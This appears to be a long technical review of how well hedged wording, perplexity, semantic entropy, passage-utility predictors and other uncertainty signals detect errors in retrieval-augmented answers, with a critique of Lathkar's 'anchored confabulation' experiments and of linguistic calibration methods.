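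More accurate systems usually produced smaller sets, but Nguyen and colleagues found that this relationship broke down when retrieval was noisy or irrelevant, especially if the model knew little about the subject. Retrieving more passages could also amplify confident errors, which fits the finding that useless passages raise confidence. They also report that exposing models to confidence cues can have the same effect, but this does not show whether the hedges in a model's own answers are reliable.

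### Passages that are correct but incomplete

Retrieved passages can be accurate but insufficient because they lack a link needed to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found that leading models often still answer correctly from memory in such cases, so it is unclear how a model should word its answer.

This limits how well hedging could predict errors, even if the model hedged exactly when the passages were insufficient. Suppose the passages are sufficient for 50 of 100 questions, and the model answers 45 of those 50 correctly and 25 of the other 50. It would then hedge on 25 of its 30 wrong answers and 25 of its 70 correct ones, so half of the hedged answers would be correct. The AUROC would be 0.74, which is better than any result for unelicited hedging on average but far from perfect.

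*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) makes a related argument about token probability. If the passages cover the answer well, an unsupported claim should be hard to predict from them, so a low probability can reveal it. If coverage is poor, the model may answer from what it learned in training, and the probability no longer measures how well the passages support the claim. The argument extends to wording, since a confident phrase can express certainty about a passage or about something the model learned in training.

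A model can also decline to answer. *GaRAGe*, by Ribeiro, Blloshmi and colleagues, tests for this with 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and private collections. People annotated each passage, so the researchers can tell whether a model used the relevant ones and whether it should have declined. The models they tested tended to summarize too much of the material instead of using only the relevant passages. Such an answer can be long, specific and free of hedges without answering the question.

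Lathkar cites a 2023 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, for the observation that models express higher confidence when passages are present but insufficient. Lathkar then tried to measure how confidence changes as the missing links are added one by one.

### Adding correct facts one at a time

The experiment used the 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions on which Lathkar's detector had shown its strongest inversion. MuSiQue breaks each question into steps and gives the answer to each step. In the earlier example about an artist's debut album, the answers are, in order, the studio's name, its director's name and the director's birth year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question four times, with the retrieved passages plus none, one, two or all three of the answers to its steps.

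Lathkar scored the wording using only hedges and specificity. The inversion score, on the same reversed scale as before (values above 0.5 mean inversion), was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

Lathkar concludes that partial evidence makes a model's answers worse before full evidence makes them better, and calls this "anchored confabulation". Lathkar argues that a model with no evidence hedges, but a model given one confirmed fact builds on it, fluently filling in the rest from memory. If that were right, a RAG system that found one of the three facts needed for an answer would produce more dangerous answers than a system that found none.

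To support the rise, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the score of 0.656. Lathkar shuffled the labels 5,000 times and counted how often a score that high occurred by chance. This test compares the score with 0.5, so it shows that the signal was inverted with one added fact, but not that the inversion was stronger than with no added facts.

With 99 questions that the graph helped and 61 that it did not, each score has a standard error of about 0.045. The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is 0.043, slightly less than one standard error. Both scores come from the same questions, so some of the random error cancels out in the difference, but the errors in the two scores would need a correlation of about 0.88 for the rise to be significant at the 5% level. The fall from 0.613 with no facts to 0.536 with three is larger, at 0.077, but it would not be significant either if the errors were independent.

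Lathkar repeated the experiment with other models, question types and ways of scoring. The "full" measure in the table is the five-feature detector, which Lathkar applied to the saved answers.

| Questions and model | Measure | No facts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hop, Sonnet | Hedges and specificity | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Three-hop, Sonnet | Full | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
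| Three-hop, Haiku | Hedges and specificity | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Three-hop, Haiku | Full | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Three-hop, Llama-3.1-8B | Hedges and specificity | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Three-hop, Sonnet, no passages | Hedges and specificity | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Two-hop, Sonnet | Hedges and specificity | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.587 | |
| Four-hop, Sonnet | Hedges and specificity | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.486 |

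Adding one fact raised the score in two of the eight rows and lowered it in six. For Sonnet, the score rose on one measure and fell on the other, even though both measures used the same answers. Haiku's score was highest with two added facts on one measure and with one on the other. Llama's score never rose above its starting point.

Lathkar explains most of these differences by arguing that weaker models need more facts before they start to fabricate, and that without passages nothing makes the fabrication look supported. But this theory is hard to refute because it allows the peak to move with the model, and it does not explain why Haiku's peak also moves with the measure. Random variation of about 0.045 per score would produce similarly scattered peaks.

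The paper also offers a formula for the number of facts that triggers the effect in a question with n hops:

k* = n/3, rounded down

This formula gives no facts for two-hop questions, one for three-hop or four-hop questions, and two for six-hop questions. It predicts that the score on four-hop questions will peak with one fact, though less strongly than on three-hop questions, but the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649. Lathkar has not tested six-hop questions. The experiment therefore found a predicted rise only on three-hop questions, and that rise disappears with the full detector.

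Two other experiments tested for the same effect. Systems such as IRCoT retrieve in several rounds, so after the first round they should often hold one link out of three. Lathkar ran such a system with GPT-4o and measured an inversion score of 0.575 at the start. The scores after the next three rounds were 0.557, 0.566 and 0.472, so none was higher than the starting score. In the other experiment, GPT-4o answered each question three times. Adding one fact raised the agreement between its answers by 0.027 on questions that the graph had helped with and by 0.003 on the rest. The 0.027 increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

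### What the fact-adding test measured

Lathkar kept the labels from the first round throughout. A question still counted as needing help if the graph-based system had beaten the original answer, even if the added facts had since led the model to a correct answer. Lathkar says in the abstract that adding one fact increases the rate of confident wrong answers, but measuring that rate would require grading the new answers. The inversion score only compares the wording of the new answers with labels that describe the old ones.

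This also weakens the argument from the three-fact condition. Lathkar takes the fall to 0.536 as proof that missing facts cause the inversion, but the third fact in a three-hop question is the answer itself. Once the prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it for every question, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to track a label based on earlier failures. The two-hop questions don't fully fit Lathkar's explanation either. Two facts complete the chain there, yet the score remained at 0.587, significantly above chance.

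The labels were based on Sonnet's answers even when other models answered. Llama's starting score of 0.616 therefore means it sounded more confident on questions where the graph had improved Sonnet's answer. Llama had shown no inversion when the labels were based on its own answers.

The average confidence of the answers is easier to interpret than the inversion score. Adding one correct fact raised Sonnet's average, as measured by the full detector, from 0.803 to 0.825 on questions the graph had helped with and from 0.773 to 0.798 on the others. Haiku's average rose from 0.756 to 0.778 on the first group and fell from 0.728 to 0.722 on the second. All four changes were smaller than 0.03. *Wrong with Confidence* found a similarly weak response after removing a detail from the question itself.

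### Taking all the passages away

Lathkar also removed the passages from the prompt and had Sonnet answer the three-hop questions from memory. Confidence, as measured by the full detector, rose from 0.611 to 0.882 on questions the graph had helped with and from 0.522 to 0.866 on the others. It should have fallen if Sonnet's wording reflected the evidence. The inversion score fell from 0.702 to 0.575.

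Lathkar infers that the inversion begins in the model's memory and that retrieval amplifies it. But the detector counts "based on the context" as a sign of doubt, and a model with no context has little reason to write that phrase. Part of the measured rise in confidence may therefore come from the model using that phrase less often rather than from greater certainty.

The size of the rise is also doubtful. The answers with passages came from Lathkar's main experiment, while the answers without them came from a new run. The fact-adding experiment also includes answers with passages and no added facts, from the same model on the same questions, and the same detector gave these average confidence scores of 0.803 and 0.773. Compared with these answers, removing the passages raised confidence by only 0.08 to 0.09, instead of 0.27 to 0.34. The difference between the two runs with passages is far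 larger than any effect of adding a fact.

The inversion scores show the same discrepancy. Removing the passages lowered the score by 0.127 in the first comparison, but by 0.019 (from 0.613 to 0.594) in the fact-adding experiment, where the score used only hedges and specificity. How much retrieval amplifies the inversion, if at all, depends heavily on the run and the measure.

Lathkar proposes a cheaper warning system based on these results. A model would first answer from memory, and the operator would treat confident answers to three-hop questions as suspect before any retrieval. Lathkar says this would keep 82% of the signal, but that ratio, like the paper's figure for the router, is calculated without subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing. Subtracting it from both scores leaves 37%. The score of 0.575, with a standard error near 0.045, is also not clearly different from chance.

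### Asking for humility or a rating

If models sound too sure when a link is missing, a prompt might correct them. Lathkar tried a "calibration notice" that told the model how many facts it had and how many were missing, and instructed it to express genuine uncertainty about the rest. A second prompt asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Both prompts ran on GPT-4o, but the baseline came from Claude Sonnet.

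| Prompt and model | What is scored | No facts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Sonnet | Wording | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Humility notice, GPT-4o | Wording | 0.560 | 0.538 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Request for a rating, GPT-4o | Wording | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| Request for a rating, GPT-4o | The rating | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

The paper reports that the humility notice reduced the inversion by 0.118 with one fact, from 0.656 to 0.538. However, the first score is Sonnet's without the notice and the second is GPT-4o's with it, so the reduction combines the effect of the notice with the difference between the models. Without the notice, GPT-4o already showed little inversion, scoring 0.527 on three-hop questions in Lathkar's main comparison and 0.557 after the first round of the retrieval experiment. Its 0.538 with the notice falls between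 the two, so these scores give no evidence that the notice had an effect. With two facts, GPT-4o's score with the notice was slightly higher than Sonnet's without it.

Lathkar argues the reduction would probably be larger on Sonnet, which has more inversion to remove. That is possible, but it assumes the notice works. Running Sonnet on the same questions with and without the notice would settle this.

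The comparison between GPT-4o's ratings and its wording is sounder because both come from the same answers. The ratings were more strongly inverted than the wording at every level (0.684 against 0.564 with one fact). The ratings could therefore be reversed to help decide when to use the graph, as Lathkar recommends. But the labels still record whether the graph had improved Sonnet's original answer, so the results show that GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings on questions where the graph had helped Sonnet. An operator would need to grade GPT-4o's own answers to learn whether a high rating on a three-hop question is a sign of error.

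## Other uncertainty signals tested on retrieved answers

In Lathkar's experiment, adding a correct fact to the prompt barely changed how confident the answers sounded. Other uncertainty signals come from the model's probabilities, repeated answers, or comparing the answer with the passages. Most require more computation than counting hedges, and researchers developed many of them for closed-book questions. In tests on retrieved answers, several of these signals fail for the same reason that confident wording does.

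### How each signal works

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were, on average, under the model:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p over the answer's n tokens) / n)

A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. If the last token had a probability of 0.05, perplexity would rise to 3.03. Perplexity averages over tokens because the product of their probabilities shrinks with every token, so a long answer would otherwise always look doubtful. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates an answer, but many commercial services withhold them.

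Token entropy also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have written. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more alternatives.

Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers, usually ten, by meaning and measures how the probability spreads over the groups. "Berlin" and "It is Berlin" belong to the same group. If eight equally likely answers are Berlin and two are Bonn, the entropy is −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2, or 0.50. If all ten have the same meaning, it is zero. Simpler versions need only the text. One subtracts the average similarity over all pairs of answers from 1, which gives 0.32 for the same split.

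The p(true) method also uses a model to evaluate its own answer. The prompt contains the model's main answer, the sampled answers, and a question about whether the main answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Support checks compare the answer with the passages. Many use a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. These checks need no access to the answering model, but they test only whether the passages support the answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each part of an answer back through the answering model to the text that contributed to it. They report that unsupported parts draw more on the model's preceding sentences than on the passages. Their method requires the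 model's weights and a trained classifier.

Finally, a small trained model can read the question and the passages and predict whether the answer will be right.

### Passages raise certainty even when they are useless

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven sampling-based measures on two older models, Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. They drew 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, sampled ten answers per question, and varied the passages. The table shows average uncertainty on PopQA, a set of factual questions. "Disagreement" is the pairwise measure described above.

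| Model and measure | No passage | Irrelevant passage | BM25 retrieval | Relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
| Llama-2, disagreement | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, disagreement | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

An irrelevant passage made Mistral's ten answers almost identical in meaning, perhaps because the model declined to answer in similar words each time. The same could happen in Lathkar's sampling test.

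A drop in uncertainty does not lower AUROC if the answers stay in the same order, but it does if wrong answers become as certain as right ones. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) measured certainty on 2,206 four-option medical exam questions, using the probability that a model gave its chosen option. Without any documents, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.51. With three irrelevant documents, the average was 0.80 to 0.84, depending on where the documents were placed in the prompt. Calibration error rose from 5.6 to between 34 and 43 percentage points, while accuracy stayed level or fell.

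Other models reacted differently. Qwen2.5-14B's probability on wrong answers hardly changed (0.55 without documents, 0.49 to 0.55 with irrelevant ones), and Llama-2-70B's did not change. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, which is fair for most of their nine models but not for Phi-3.5. Their figures for a second dataset, PubMedQA, are unusable because the rows with documents repeat the first dataset's numbers. Those numbers include entropies near 1.38, but PubMedQA questions have three options, so their entropy can't exceed 1.10.

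*Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence as a number. Adding a retrieved document made the model's answers more accurate but also increased its calibration error, because its confidence rose more than its accuracy.

### Five conditions for a useful measure

Soudani and colleagues expressed the problem as five conditions. Each compares how uncertain a model is about its answer with and without retrieved passages. Their example question asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

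| | Answer without passages | Answer with passages | What the passages support | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise |
| 5 | Either | The same | Neither (off topic) | Stay about the same |

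All seven measures met conditions 1 and 3, which require uncertainty to fall, but this is easy when passages lower uncertainty in general. On average, none met conditions 2 and 4. With passages from the Contriever retriever, Llama-2's semantic entropy on PopQA fell from 4.10 to 3.38 when it kept a wrong answer, and from 4.19 to 3.41 when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. For Llama-2, only the two measures that give more weight to meaningful words met condition 5, and only on some datasets. For Mistral, every measure met it on PopQA but not on the other datasets.

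The version of the test behind these figures assumes that the passages contradict every answer marked wrong by the answer key, although retrievers often return passages that neither support nor contradict the answer. Soudani and colleagues also ran a version in which a natural language inference model checked for contradictions, and the measures failed conditions 2 and 4 there too. The results with a hand-picked relevant passage are a further check, because that evidence does support the right answer. Semantic entropy still fell clearly under condition 4, from 4.83 to 3.69, so a model that abandons a right answer does become more certain even with good evidence in the prompt. Under condition 2, it fell only from 4.39 to 4.11, which was not significant.

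The conditions also assume that passages are true and do not conflict. If an outdated encyclopedia page leads a model to change its answer from "Berlin" to "Bonn", condition 3 requires the model's uncertainty to fall. A measure that met all five conditions would therefore still not flag errors caused by false sources.

### A correction that depends on support

To repair the measures, Soudani and colleagues multiply the uncertainty by a factor:

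corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − α) × uncertainty

α = 0.05 × agreement + 0.05 × support for the old answer + 0.90 × support for the new answer

Agreement measures whether the answers with and without passages mean the same thing. In the best version, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck scores how well the passages support the answer, from 0 to 1. When the answer is unchanged, full support gives an α of 1 and shrinks the uncertainty to a fifth of its original value, while no support gives an α of 0.05 and increases the uncertainty by 15%.

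For Llama-2 with Contriever, the correction raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. Two measures based on the similarity of the sampled answers gained about 0.07 to 0.10, but an entropy measure that does not group answers by meaning gained only 0.03 to 0.05. The labels come from exact matching, so some answers labeled as errors may be correct but written as full sentences.

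Soudani and colleagues attribute the gain to better compliance with the conditions. After the correction, semantic entropy met condition 4 more often on all three datasets, but it met condition 2 more often only on TriviaQA, where the share of cases rose from 35.8% to 49.8%. On Natural Questions that share fell from 33.8% to 32.5%, and on PopQA it stayed at 31.5%. The limit on the factor may be one reason. It can raise uncertainty by at most 20%, which would take the PopQA average from 3.38 to 4.06, still below the 4.10 measured without passages. Much of the improvement may come from lowering the uncertainty of well-supported answers, since support for the new answer has 90% of the weight. The main comparison has no row for the support score alone, so it is unclear how much the ten samples add. The full method needs those samples, an extra answer without passages, and a second model to check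 support.

### Perplexity on answers of equal length

Length can distort a comparison between signals if the unsupported answers are longer. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* removes this distortion by selecting supported and unsupported answers with the same distribution of word counts. Four open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD normally. They also produced versions with one planted unsupported claim, such as a different name or date, a plausible extra detail, or a false link between two retrieved facts. In the matched sample, length alone scored between 0.50 and 0.53.

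Perplexity scored between 0.81 and 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. In every combination it beat the best of three support checks, which scored between 0.68 and 0.84. If an operator set the threshold so that at least 95% of flagged answers were unsupported, perplexity would flag a median of 37% of all unsupported answers.

Length performed near chance because of how the answers were selected, so the result does not show how well length works on unselected answers. The researchers did not test hedges or specificity. A planted wrong date would leave both almost unchanged.

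Planted claims are also easier to detect with perplexity than natural errors. The model wrote the altered answer under an instruction to add something unsupported, but the researchers calculated its probability under the normal prompt, where such text tends to be improbable. The model makes a natural error under the same prompt that is used for scoring, so the wrong words are less likely to stand out as improbable.

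The researchers next collected natural errors by giving the models only one passage. In two combinations, perplexity became an inverted signal:

| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 |
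| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 2 | 42 | 0.634 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 4 | 33 | 0.620 |

The researchers read the failed cases and found two patterns. In some, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model filled it in from memory, producing a probable but unsupported answer. Lathkar gives the same explanation for confident wording on three-hop questions, so the internal signal and the surface signal may fail under the same condition. In other cases, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not support.

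With a second passage, perplexity returned to about 0.75 for Gemma and Qwen, but the one-passage rows come from a separate run, and the share of unsupported answers also fell by more than half. The 0.200 figure is based on only seven supported answers and has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.40. Llama stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of passages. Across repeated samples with one passage, perplexity performed worse as unsupported answers became more common (Spearman correlation −0.81).

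### Natural answers in RAGTruth

RAGTruth's human-annotated answers can be used to test uncertainty signals on errors that models made themselves rather than planted ones. The question-answering part has 5,767 answers from six models to 989 questions, and 29.6% of the answers contain unsupported content. The share ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

On the 875 test answers, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584. Average token probability reached 0.632, and a trained combination of probabilities and similarity to the passages reached 0.643. The four models that supplied the probabilities had not written the answers, which may explain part of the drop from the results on planted errors. In a live system, a model would normally score its own text. This test did not include length, which had tied with the best uncertainty measure when Agnimo and colleagues compared them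 on all of RAGTruth.

Comparing answers with their passages by similarity did no better. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) built a graph for each answer, with points for the question, the passages and the answer's longer sentences. A line connects two points if their meanings are similar enough according to a text-encoding model. A sentence with no line to any passage counts as unsupported. Five features of the graph together had an AUROC of 0.556 on the same 875 answers. The share of sentences connected to a passage had a slightly higher AUROC by itself, 0.589.

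The method fails on unsupported claims that resemble the evidence. When GPT-4 was asked how to clean under laptop keys without removing them, it added an unsupported step in wording close to the passages, and the answer received a perfect score. Unsupported answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral scored higher on average than supported ones, while supported answers scored higher for the three Llama-2 models, as expected. Shen infers that the model families hallucinate in different ways.

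That inference is weaker than it looks because the reversal depended on the similarity threshold. It occurred when Shen set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.4, but at 0.6 and 0.7 all six models showed the expected pattern. The lower thresholds may have counted shared subject matter as support. Shen also reversed the score for GPT and Mistral answers, which raised the overall AUROC to 0.669, but within each family the score was close to chance, at 0.524 and 0.509. The gain must therefore come from comparisons between families, since Llama-2 answers were unsupported much more often. At the rates in the full set, flagging every Llama-2 answer without reading it would give an AUROC of about 0.64.

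### A correlation of 0.85

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal signal, token entropy, on 2,000 retrieved answers. Average entropy over the first 30 tokens of each answer had a reported correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. Among answers with entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated.

The 0.85 is a correlation, not an AUROC, and it probably does not describe individual answers marked right or wrong. If the chance of hallucination ranged from 6% to 72%, the correlation across such answers could not exceed about 0.7. The published graph plots average hallucination rates for bands of entropy, and averaging produces much higher correlations because it removes the variation between answers. Giving each answer a graded score could also raise the correlation. The methods section does not state who or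 what judged the 2,000 answers.

The test questions also made the signal look better. They came from one set about financial regulatory filings, which included misleading passages chosen to trigger high entropy. Adding such extreme cases widens the range of entropy, which tends to raise a correlation. The two percentages still suggest that very high entropy is a useful warning on this kind of material, but they leave out answers with entropy between 0.6 and 1.8.

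Olufadewa and colleagues used entropy to decide when a low-compute RAG system should pass a question to a model that reads the full documents. The combined system passed 18.2% of questions to that model and scored 56.9% on one benchmark, compared with 41.2% for the RAG system alone and 58.4% for full reading. The result is stronger evidence for the whole design than for entropy, because a separate classifier also sent some questions directly to full reading and the main comparison doesn't include a system that passes on the same share of questions at random.

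### Predicting whether a passage will help

If certainty can mislead once the passages are in the prompt, an operator can instead estimate the quality of the passages. Lathkar's self-rating, which used a prompt to do this, was barely better than chance. Trained predictors have done much better, although on different questions and labels.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, define a passage's utility for a particular model. They give the model one passage and a training question, then combine two scores:

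utility = (accuracy + support) / 2

Accuracy is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and support is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passage implies the answer. A right answer has a utility of 1 if the passage fully supports it and 0.5 if it comes from memory with no support. For the question "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?", a passage naming Linda Davis led the model to the right answer. Two passages about Reba McEntire's other duets led it to the wrong singers.

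The researchers trained a small language model to rank passages by utility and to predict whether each would lead to a correct answer. For a new question, the model scores each of the five retrieved passages separately, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence. This takes one pass of the small model per passage, whereas semantic entropy requires the large model to generate ten answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six sets of questions.

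| Signal | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| p(true) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Passage utility had its largest advantage on a dataset of questions about things that do not exist, scoring 0.80 to 0.82 while p(true) never exceeded 0.68. Even when a model assigns high confidence to an answer about an invented person, a predictor can detect that no passage mentions that person. The study also counted refusals as errors, which probably also helped passage utility, because models tend to refuse when the passages are useless.

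Filtering questions by utility score could make a small model competitive with a large one. When Gemma-2-2B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest utility scores, it was right 68% of the time. Gemma-2-27B was right 65% of the time when it answered every question, and 74% with the same filter.

The predictor doesn't use the answer as input, so it can't detect when a model draws a wrong answer from a good passage. Because the method takes the highest passage score, one good passage gives high confidence even if the other four contradict it. In the NOVA experiment, contradictory passages made answers less accurate. The method may also need changing for multi-hop questions, where no single passage is enough. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested only short answers that usually appear in one passage, and they trained a separate predictor for each model and task.

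CalibRAG, the system by Jang and colleagues, predicts whether a person who relies on the answer will decide correctly. In training, one copy of Llama-3.1-8B writes guidance from a retrieved document, and another copy simulates the person by reading the guidance and making the decision ten times. The share of correct decisions becomes the training label for a predictor built on the same model's internal representations. In use, CalibRAG scores 20 documents and keeps the one with the highest score. If that score is below 0.5, the system can rewrite the search query and try again.

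This study also tested confidence in words. As one of the comparisons, the researchers trained the model to attach a term such as "Doubtful" or "Likely" to its guidance. These are the results with Contriever:

| Signal | AUROC, Natural Questions | AUROC, WebQA | ECE, Natural Questions | ECE, WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained confidence words | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Trained confidence number | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
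| CalibRAG | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The words did about as well as unelicited hedging did in closed-book tests, and far worse than the numbers. The model was trained to add these words as labels, so they are only indirect evidence about hedges inside an answer. The three systems also produced different answers, because CalibRAG chose its own documents. A version of CalibRAG that kept the retriever's top-ranked document scored 0.76 on WebQA with BM25, compared with 0.69 for the trained number, so choosing better documents does not explain the whole difference.

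### Signals side by side

The best results below come from different datasets, models and definitions of error, so they can't be ranked against each other. The last column shows whether each study tested a surface signal on the same answers.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Best reported result | Known failure | Surface signal tested on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | AUROC 0.91, on planted claims (*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*) | Inverted in two tests with one passage | Length only, matched to be near chance |
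| Early token entropy | Probabilities of alternative tokens | Almost none | Correlation 0.85 (Olufadewa and colleagues) | Unclear labels and one specialized dataset | No |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and their probabilities | About tenfold | AUROC 0.79 (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Falls even with irrelevant passages | No |
| p(true) | Probability of "True", repeated answers | More than tenfold, with a long prompt | AUROC 0.88 (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Questions about things that do not exist | No |
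| Semantic entropy corrected for support | As above, plus the passages | More than tenfold | AUROC 0.80 (Soudani and colleagues) | False passages count as support | No |
| Similarity to passages | Answer and passages | A small encoding model | AUROC 0.59 (Shen) | Unsupported claims that resemble the passages | No |
| Passage utility | Question and passages, graded training answers | One small-model pass per passage | AUROC 0.86 (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Ignores the answer and conflicts between passages | No |
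| CalibRAG | Model internals, simulated decisions for training | Scoring 20 documents | AUROC 0.77 (Jang and colleagues) | Not tested on decisions by real people | Trained confidence words, on the same questions but different answers |

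## Attempts to make wording match the chance of being right

Some of the signals in the previous section predicted errors better than the hedging that models add without being asked. Researchers have tried to make the wording of answers reflect such signals, so that "probably" appears where the answer is probably right and "I am not sure" where it may well be wrong. Some researchers rewrite the finished answer, while others change the model that writes it.

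Making a model sound less sure in general is easier than making it sound less sure specifically when it is wrong. Lowering the confidence of every answer from an overconfident model by the same amount reduces the expected calibration error (ECE), but does not change AUROC because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

### Looking up the right hedge

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rewriting an answer so that its wording matches its chance of being right. The method retrieves hedging phrases from a list, not passages as the name might suggest, and it works the same way whether the answer came from documents or from the model's memory.

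Because readers disagree about what a hedge means, Yeh and colleagues describe each phrase with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average, α / (α + β), is how sure the phrase sounds to a typical reader, and a larger sum α + β means readers agree more closely. For example, a phrase sounds 60% sure on average whether α = 12 and β = 8 or α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, but readers disagree much more in the second case.

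The "readers" are three small language models. To build the list, another model worked each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as variations on "The neighbour is home." Each reader rated every sentence three times, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase.

Suppose a model answers the question about the university's founding year 20 times, and 18 of the answers are 1876. That gives α = 18 and β = 2, or a confidence of 90%. Answers with this much agreement may be right less than 90% of the time, so the method corrects the confidence p:

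corrected confidence = σ(w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Yeh and colleagues fit w and b on 30% of the questions, using answers already graded as right or wrong. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.7, for example, 90% becomes 60%. The sum α + β stays at 20, so 60% gives a target of α = 12 and β = 8. The method finds the 30 phrases with the closest averages and keeps the five whose whole curves match best. A language model then uses these five phrases to rewrite the answer, perhaps as "The university was probably founded in 1876."

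The starting confidence can also come from token probability, or from how sure the original answer sounds to the reader models.

### Better calibration without much better detection

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Of their three tests, SQuAD 2.0 is the closest to RAG because it supplies a background text with each question. The models answered MMLU and TruthfulQA without a supplied text. The table gives averages over the five models. ECE and AUROC are both calculated from the reader models' ratings of how sure the wording sounds.

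| Wording | SQuAD 2.0: ECE | SQuAD 2.0: AUROC | MMLU: ECE | MMLU: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Prompt asks for hedges | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten from the original wording | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten from token probability | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
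| Rewritten from agreement between samples | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

Starting from the original wording on SQuAD 2.0, the method cut ECE by 43%, but AUROC stayed at chance. The original answers sounded 84% sure and were right 56% of the time, and the correction removed most of that gap. It could not help identify which answers were wrong, because it applied the same formula to all of them.

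Agreement between samples did better, raising the AUROC of the wording from 0.50 to 0.59. But the agreement score itself had an AUROC of 0.65 on these questions, so the method lost about 40% of the score's advantage over guessing when it turned the score into words. It lost little or nothing on the two closed-book sets. An operator who has already generated 20 samples can detect more errors in answers based on supplied text by using the score directly. The rewritten hedge is mainly useful to readers, who see only the answer.

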